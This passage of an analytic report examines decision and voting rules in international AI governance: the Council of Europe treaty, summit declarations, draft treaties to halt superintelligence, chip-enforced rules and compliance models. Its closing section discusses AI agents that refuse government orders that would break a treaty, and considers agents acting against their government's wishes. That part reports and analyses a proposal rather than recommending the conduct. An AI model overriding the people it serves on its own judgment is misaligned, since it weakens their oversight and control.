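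Governments also resisted detailed rules on AI research because they feared the rules would slow innovation. Campaign groups complained that the treaty left out the companies and security agencies most likely to violate people's rights, but they won a requirement that governments assess AI's effects on human rights and democracy.

The voting rule does not explain how the United States got its way on private companies. The Council of Europe's ministers can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, which is 31 votes if all 46 members take part. The EU's members had 27 votes and needed only four more, but winning a vote would not have made the United States sign.

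Several EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They also gave up little at home, because the AI Act already applies to private companies in the EU.

Ten parties signed the treaty when it opened in September 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay, Montenegro and Liechtenstein had also signed by September 2025, bringing the total to 17. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It did not have enough ratifications in November 2025, but Hoxtell thought it probably would get them. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU ratify it.

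Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. The exemption for companies may therefore have secured only a signature from the United States, which pressed hardest for it, much as the 1994 changes to the seabed treaty did. The exemption may still have been worthwhile, since Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom had also asked for it and signed. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations.

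Even after the treaty takes effect, compliance figures may be weak evidence of its influence. EU countries can meet their obligations by applying the AI Act, which they would have to do anyway. Canada or Japan would be a better test if either ratified it and then changed its laws.

The parties will also have to decide how much information each government must publish about its own compliance. After the treaty enters into force, they will write the rules of procedure for their meetings, so the first countries to ratify will have the most influence over this. Strict reporting requirements would make implementation easier to check but might deter other countries from joining.

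The Council of Europe has already developed a voluntary method for assessing the risks of AI systems, called HUDERIA, and tested it with members and observers. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training session in June 2025. Any country can use the method without joining the treaty, so wide use of it would not by itself show that the treaty was working.

### Declarations at AI summits

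Governments have also adopted declarations at a series of international AI summits. These are political statements with no legal force. Each government decides whether to sign, and one that refuses cannot stop the others from adopting the text. Companies and campaign groups also attend the summits, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that states still control the negotiation and implementation of such commitments.

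| Summit | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Signed | Signed |

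At Bletchley Park, in England, governments warned that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Paris declaration focused more on making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States refused to sign it, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech in Paris to attack excessive regulation. The United Kingdom also refused, saying the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

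The New Delhi declaration attracted the most signatures, including those of the United States and China. In it, governments promoted voluntary projects but made no concrete commitments. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, the same month, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of 20 principles for military AI, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

These results suggest that a host can get more signatures by asking for less. No government has a veto, but the host of a summit usually wants both the United States and China to sign, which gives them influence over the wording. The summits also differed in subject and in who attended, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris, so the wording was not the only reason for the differences in signatures.

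Some governments have acted on what they discussed at the summits. At Bletchley Park, they agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Around the time of the first summit, the United Kingdom and the United States announced government institutes for testing AI models. Other countries followed, and the institutes formed an international network in November 2024.

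In Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks before the Paris summit. Several did, but others missed the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published versions of their plans before Seoul, so the promise cannot explain all the plans.

Whether a government signed the Paris declaration has been a poor guide to what it does about AI safety. The United Kingdom and the United States both refused to sign but kept their testing institutes. The United Kingdom renamed its institute the AI Security Institute the same week it refused. In June 2025 the United States removed the word "safety" from its institute's name and gave it a new mission that put more weight on innovation. Many of the countries that signed have no such institute.

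## Decision rules in proposed agreements on advanced AI

No treaty yet limits how capable AI may become. Researchers have drafted agreements that would, and the drafts specify who could change the limits and what would happen when governments disagreed. Nobody has tried these rules, so they can be judged only by theory and by the record of similar rules elsewhere.

### Two drafts of a ban on superintelligence

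The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published two draft treaties in 2025. Both would ban artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, so it wants to stop development until researchers know how to proceed safely, which could take decades.

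The September draft appeared as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article III would create an agency run mainly by a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the parties would elect the other ten. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but appointing or removing the agency's director would need a two-thirds majority.

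The November draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) replaced this council with one that at first has only two members, the United States and China. Each can veto any decision.

| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members | United States and China, with others possibly added later |
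| Inspecting a suspected site | Majority of the council | Both members |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of the council | Both members |
| Amending the treaty | Every party | Both members |
| Paying the regular budget | All parties | Council members |

Both drafts limit the computing power that developers may use to train an AI model. The November version bans training that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval for anything above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

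If delay would be dangerous, the director can change these limits immediately, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. Under the September draft, the council has 24 hours to seek consensus on such a change and then votes. If all 15 members vote, eight can keep a stricter limit in force, even if the United States and China both oppose it.

The United States and China could not block changes to the limits on training by refusing to amend the treaty. Under Article XIV of the September draft, an amendment needs every party's acceptance, but a council majority can change definitions and technical limits without an amendment. The training limits would burden the two countries more than any other provision, and they are also the easiest for a majority to change.

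The reasons for the September council come largely from nuclear agreements. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have failed without the five permanent members of the Security Council, and bases the voting procedures on those of the IAEA's board. The drafters add that they are not policymakers or experts in international law.

Scher and colleagues give more practical reasons for the smaller council. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement would work without them, and the agreement is easier to change if fewer states have to consent. Other powerful countries will join only if it suits their interests, so the draft leaves them to negotiate for council seats. However, adding a member would require both founders' consent, so each could keep out the other's allies.

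### The veto over inspections

The November draft gives a suspected violator the veto that the Baruch Plan was meant to remove. If the United States had evidence of a secret training project in China, China could veto both an inspection and a formal finding that it had broken the agreement.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting each country check the other without a vote. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, on site, any training above the lower limit. The agreement's technical staff must share everything they learn with both governments, and each government can also use its own satellites and spies. This resembles the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side judged for itself whether the other was complying.

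The September council could order an inspection of the United States or China by majority vote. But its inspectors would still need the country to let them in, and the majority could not easily punish either country for refusing. The vote's main advantage would be making a refusal public and clearly illegal.

### Legitimacy and deadlock

The two council members could themselves change the November agreement for every party. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the council members could ignore their suggestions. Most treaties would let a government decline a change it disliked, but this one would not. A government could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and handing over or disabling its large clusters of AI chips.

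India or Brazil might still accept these terms to gain access to AI chips, since the agreement would deny chips to countries that don't join. But governments that join for this reason may not think the rules are fair, and the council would depend on them to find hidden chips and monitor researchers in their own countries. Elected seats would help. So would chambered voting, as in the International Seabed Authority, if a group of smaller states could block some decisions.

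The two-member council could also deadlock. If the director tightened a limit and either country objected, the old limit would return after 30 days. An unchanged limit becomes weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ calculations what had taken nine times as many two years earlier.

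The proposal would restrict research to slow this progress, but it would also let the director adjust the limits. The veto would therefore favour the member that wanted looser limits, at least while efficiency kept improving. If the limits instead tightened automatically every year unless both members agreed to stop the tightening, the rule would favour the more cautious member.

### States outside the agreement

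An agreement would need both the United States and China, but the two countries alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The drafters expect the two countries to persuade nearly every other state to join by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and by threatening sanctions. Members would stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its status is disputed, so the drafters suggest a separate arrangement for it, like the one under which it already accepts IAEA inspections.

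As a last resort, the drafts allow "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities. *Article XII* of the September draft allows them against members and non-members, and *Article XV* still allows them against a state that has withdrawn. Protective Actions do not require a prior council vote. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would not have to enforce the ban on non-members, but would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures by others.

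Because a treaty cannot bind a state that never joined, the drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many governments would deny that training an AI model counts as an armed attack, or as a threat that justifies striking first. The threat of force would also be least believable against nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, some of which might be among those most able to build advanced AI.

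Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with a joint declaration, then exchanging confidential information about AI systems and giving notice of large training projects, before negotiating limits. An early violation would do less damage than a later one, and each government would learn whether the other kept its word.

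### A treaty that pauses development only when necessary

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less restrictive treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold, but would have to submit their models, information security and management to audits. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

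Governments would first have to agree on the threshold. It ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, a 10,000-fold difference. Some proposals include yearly revisions and others include revisions every couple of months, so states would need a way to change the threshold without ratifying a new treaty each time.

The effect of the power to pause would depend on how many institutes had to agree. If every institute had to vote for a pause, the government least worried about AI could keep a project going. If any one institute could order a pause, the most worried government could stop projects everywhere, and a government might use a safety objection to delay a rival. A two-thirds vote would avoid both problems, but the institutes could then order a pause in the United States or China that the government there might refuse to carry out.

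The outcome would also depend on whether danger or safety has to be proved. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers want tests that could convince policymakers a model is dangerous, while others would make developers prove that it is safe. Existing tests cannot reliably prove safety. If the institutes could not agree on the evidence, development would continue under the first approach and stop under the second. This choice could therefore matter more than the number of votes needed for a pause.

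### How the limits would end

Any agreement to limit AI development also needs rules for relaxing the limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the treaty once it had succeeded.

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree on these conditions. If they did not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

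If extending a fixed-term agreement requires everyone's consent, the party that most wants to resume development has the strongest position. It can refuse every condition and wait for the agreement to expire, much as the United States let the WTO's Appellate Body lapse by blocking appointments. The November MIRI draft has no end date, so its limits continue until both council members agree to relax them, which gives the more cautious member the advantage. Finke suggests a possible compromise in which the consent of a chosen group of parties is enough to move to the next phase.

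Finke warns that developers who expected a fixed term to expire could get ready to expand as soon as it did. Governments might then have less than five years to deal with the risks.

Finke would let a state leave after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, while MIRI's proposal would require 12 months. He chose four months because the fastest large data centre so far took about that long to build, and he wants members to be able to respond if an outsider starts catching up. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include a withdrawal clause. But an easy exit could help a member that wanted to resume development for its own advantage.

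### Weighted voting in a joint AI project

Governments could instead build advanced AI together. Forethought considers how such a project might make decisions and points to Intelsat, the international organisation that set up a global system of communications satellites in the 1960s. The United States could have built the system alone, but it accepted some limits on its control because an international organisation would be better received abroad.

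Intelsat initially divided votes by telephone traffic. All later members together could have no more than 17%, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision, the members first sought unanimity. If that failed, the United States could go ahead with the support of others holding 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least one European government. After 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5%, which it could get without European support, for decisions on the satellites' design, budgets, contracts and launches.

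Suppose a joint AI project used these rules and gave 55% of the votes to the United States, 33% to European countries, 7% to Japan and 5% to Canada. The United States would at first need a European partner to adopt a decision, because Japan and Canada together have only 12%. After 60 days, the support of Japan and Canada would be enough. European governments could therefore delay a decision and bargain over it, but could not stop it indefinitely. The other members could not adopt anything without the United States.

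These rules suited a satellite project because its members mainly wanted to avoid delay. In an AI project, some members might want to delay a training run because they thought it was unsafe. Other members could then use the 60-day rule to overrule them when their warning mattered most. The project could use the rule for budgets and contracts but require broader agreement to train a more capable model.

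Under Intelsat's permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. An important decision needed either two thirds of the weighted vote or the support of all but three board members. With 40%, the United States could usually prevent a two-thirds majority, but it could not block the second route alone, so it needed allies even to stop a decision.

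Forethought tentatively thinks that Western allies would accept weighted voting, especially if members paid a large part of the costs, as they probably would in an AI project. China is less likely to accept a permanent minority share. Intelsat's satellites worked even though the Soviet Union was not a member at first. But a joint project meant to prevent an AI race would not prevent one if China ran a rival project.

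### AI chips that accept only approved rules

States that distrust each other might prefer to build an agreement's rules into hardware. In *Part III* of a study of such technology, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with a security processor that checks or controls how people use the chips. In one version, each chip follows rules that governments can update, but it accepts new rules only if the required governments have digitally signed them.

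Every government in a small group of approvers would have to sign new rules. Each version would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, so that users had to install the next one. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, a majority of them could extend the old ones.

Suppose the approvers are three states, and the current version of the agreement lets developers use up to 100 units of computing power to train a model. The first state prefers a limit of 20, the second 60 and the third 100. Each likes a limit less the further it is from its own choice. The first two propose 60, and the third refuses to sign.

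What happens next depends on what the chips do when a version expires:

| When the current rules expire | Limit in force | New limits that all three would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Two states extend them | 100 | None |
| Chips switch to a restrictive fallback | 10 | Above 10 and below 30 |
| Chips lock down | 0 | Above 0 and below 40 |

With an extension, the second and third states can keep the limit at 100. The second would prefer 60, but 100 is closer to 60 than zero is. The refusal therefore works, as Underdal's law would predict. Aarne and Petrie likewise say that the approver most willing to take risks would largely determine the rules.

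If the approvers cannot extend the rules, a refusal hurts the third state most. With a restrictive fallback, developers could still run small computations and perhaps some approved models, but could not do advanced research. The third state would then accept any limit between 10 and 30 rather than get none of its own proposals. The first state has the strongest position because it wants a limit of 20 and is already close to that.

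A total lockdown would be worse for all three states, so even the first would now accept anything up to 40 to avoid it. In this example, the harsher default therefore leads to a looser agreement. A real lockdown would do more damage than a training limit of zero, because it would also stop the AI systems that hospitals and companies already use. Aarne and Petrie worry that one government could use the threat of a lockdown to extract excessive concessions.

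If a majority can extend the rules, no single state can make that threat, but two acting together still can. If the second state preferred a limit of 40 instead of 60, it would rather see the rules lapse than continue at 100. The first two states could then refuse an extension until the third accepted stricter rules. Aarne and Petrie note that some governments might welcome this pressure, for example to demand a fairer share of AI's benefits. If instead one signature were enough for an extension, a state that had approved stricter rules could still prolong the old ones.

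### Why a powerful state would resist a two-of-three rule

The approvers could instead adopt new rules whenever two of the three agreed. The first and second states could then impose a limit of 60. If a decision requires k of n votes, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. Here that is two votes, so no state could block a decision alone, because each has only one.

A powerful country would worry about more than the limit itself because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, the other countries could write rules that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly in that country, or threaten to do so to make it share its technology. Governments could try to ban discriminatory rules in advance, but such rules are hard to define precisely enough for a chip to detect. A country might accept majority rule if it did not know whether it would be outvoted, but the leading AI powers know they are ahead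 and have reason to expect that they would be.

A government that loses a vote can usually avoid carrying out the decision. Hungary, for example, refused to accept asylum seekers after other EU states outvoted it. Chips that applied the new rules automatically would also remove that option. A state would then lose more from a decision it opposed, so on Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning it should insist on a higher voting threshold or a veto. Better enforcement could therefore make states less willing to accept majority rule.

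With a fallback, an outvoted state would lose less because it could reject the new rules and keep a basic level of computing. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would give up advanced AI research indefinitely, and they expect the fallback to be hard to build into early chips.

They also describe a system in which rules can only become looser. Governments might choose it after a serious accident, starting with a ban on most large computations and then approving safe uses one by one. A veto would then favor caution, because no new use would be legal until every approver agreed. But governments could not tighten the rules after a mistake.

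### When leaving the agreement would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to find out when two rival powers would keep such an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1 to each of them. Winning an AI race is worth V, and losing it is worth nothing. A race has a probability c of ending in a catastrophe, which is also worth nothing to both. The state that secretly breaks the agreement first wins the race with probability w if there is no catastrophe. Each state therefore has reason to stay if

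V(1 − c)w < 1.

If V is 1.5 and c is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as w is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that monitoring could detect a violation soon enough to keep the violator's chance of winning below that. If the danger is great enough, nobody should break the agreement even if certain to win. This happens when c is above 1 − 1/V, or 33% in the example. (They print this threshold as 1/V, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/V.)

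| Value of winning (V) | Chance of catastrophe (c) | Stable if the first violator's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

The result depends heavily on V. Aarne and Petrie set V at 1.5, partly because they assume that states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. If states valued extra territory and resources in full, V could be from 2 to 10. If V were 5, the agreement would fail even if a violator's rival responded so quickly that each had an equal chance of winning.

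The model also gives defeat by a rival the same value as human extinction, which is 0. Aarne and Petrie accept that most governments would prefer defeat to extinction. If defeat had a value of 0.3, the 74% in the first row would fall to about 68%.

The leading country may have little reason to join. With V at 1.5 and an 80% chance of winning, it would stay out if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at 10% but join at 20%. The weaker side could also offer concessions to make cooperation worth more to the leader.

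This model does not include voting, but it can show why being outvoted matters. Suppose a majority adopts rules that reduce the value of staying in the agreement from 1 to 0.8 for one state. With V at 1.5 and c at 10%, that state would break the agreement if its chance of winning were above 59%, rather than above 74%. Majority decisions could therefore push a pivotal state into a race it would otherwise avoid.

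Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforced the rules. If one side left a monitored agreement, the other could respond at once. If chips restricted both sides and one escaped the restrictions, the other would still be bound and could fall further behind.

### Applying the compliance condition to AI

Maggi and Morelli's condition for compliance also applies to agreements on AI, although they did not write about AI. If an outvoted state gains G by refusing to comply, and future cooperation is worth U per round, the state complies only if its discount factor δ is at least G/(G + U).

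Three kinds of AI agreement differ greatly in how tempting it is to refuse, and in how much they need every state:

| | Halt on development | Shared safety standards | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal states | United States, China and any other country that could soon catch up | Mainly countries with leading developers | Probably none |
| Gain from defecting | Possibly a lasting military and economic lead | Lower costs and faster releases | Less embarrassment and fewer disclosed secrets |
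| Value of partial participation | Some extra time | Safer models in the countries taking part | Useful lessons from every report |

As an invented example, suppose future cooperation is worth 0.1 per round in each case, and the gain from defecting is 5 for a halt, 0.5 for safety standards and 0.05 for incident reporting. Cooperation then requires a δ of at least 0.98, 0.83 and 0.33 respectively, so a government might report incidents faithfully and still break a halt.

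In practice, the value of cooperation would differ across the three. If leaders believed that a halt was preventing a catastrophe, they might value it at 1 per round instead of 0.1, and the required δ would fall from 0.98 to 0.83. They would also expect to gain less from defecting, since they might not survive the race. Convincing the leading governments that the danger is real could therefore improve compliance more than changing the voting rule.

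The condition also assumes that the others can withdraw their cooperation after a violation. A state that gained a decisive lead in AI might no longer need that cooperation, so the threat of losing it would not deter the state, however patient it was. For the threat to work, the others would have to discover the violation and respond before the lead became decisive. Reputation, which Finke considers the main reason to comply if states cannot stop each other directly, might also matter less to a government that expected to dominate the rest.

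A majority vote to halt advanced AI development would achieve little if the United States or China opposed it. Both would need to agree, whatever the formal rule, and so would other countries as they became able to build advanced AI. A majority could still make decisions that did not depend on these countries, such as how to monitor smaller ones. But the smaller countries might ask why they could be outvoted when the two most dangerous countries could not.

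Majority decisions are more workable for safety standards. If two thirds of countries required developers to test their models, those models could be safer even if some governments refused. These countries could also require the same tests for foreign models entering their markets, much as ports can enforce shipping rules on ships from objecting states. This would work best if the markets were large, and it would help less against a model so dangerous that a single untested copy could cause worldwide harm.

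A right to object could make majority-adopted standards easier to accept. But as in the shipping talks, it might not satisfy the United States, because American AI companies would still have to meet the standards in any majority country that applied them to imports.

Members of an incident-reporting agreement could decide by simple majority what form reports take and what counts as a serious incident. They could share full reports only with governments that also report, which would give others a reason to take part. The main difficulty would be that a missing report can mean either that no incident occurred or that someone concealed one.

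They should also be careful about using the same reports to decide when to relax limits on development. Finke considers an absence of incidents as one possible condition for relaxing them, and warns that someone could cause incidents to keep the limits in place. A company or government that wanted looser limits would probably be tempted not to report incidents, which could make a reporting system that had worked well on its own less reliable.

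### AI agents that follow treaties

AI could also take over part of implementation. The article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) designed to serve them loyally but refuse any instruction that would violate a particular treaty. If the design worked, other states could trust a government's promise to comply without watching everything its agents did.

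The proposal would address three difficulties with agreements on advanced AI. Monitoring can expose military and commercial secrets, promises to share AI's benefits may be hard to enforce later, and AI agents could become very good at finding loopholes. The proposal would require the agents to interpret the treaty sincerely, under either the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention or special rules with a court or tribunal to settle disputes.

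The proposal would make it harder for an official to break a treaty by giving an unlawful order, because the AI agents responsible for the work would refuse. As governments relied more on AI agents, violating a treaty without them would become slower and more expensive. This would reduce the gain from defecting, in Maggi and Morelli's terms.

Agents that refuse unlawful orders would do less to prevent violations by inaction, such as Hungary's failure to offer places to asylum seekers. To correct that failure, Hungary's agents would have had to act against the government's wishes. The article allows for treaties that compel agents to act as well as restrain them, but governments would probably be much more reluctant to accept such agents.

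Governments would also have to decide who could amend the treaty that the agents followed. If a majority could, an outvoted government's own agents would start enforcing a decision it had opposed. A powerful state would object to this for the same reason it would object to chips that accepted rules from two out of three approvers, and would probably demand a veto over amendments. Without one, it could use ordinary agents for the work it considered most important, unless the treaty forbade this and other states could check.
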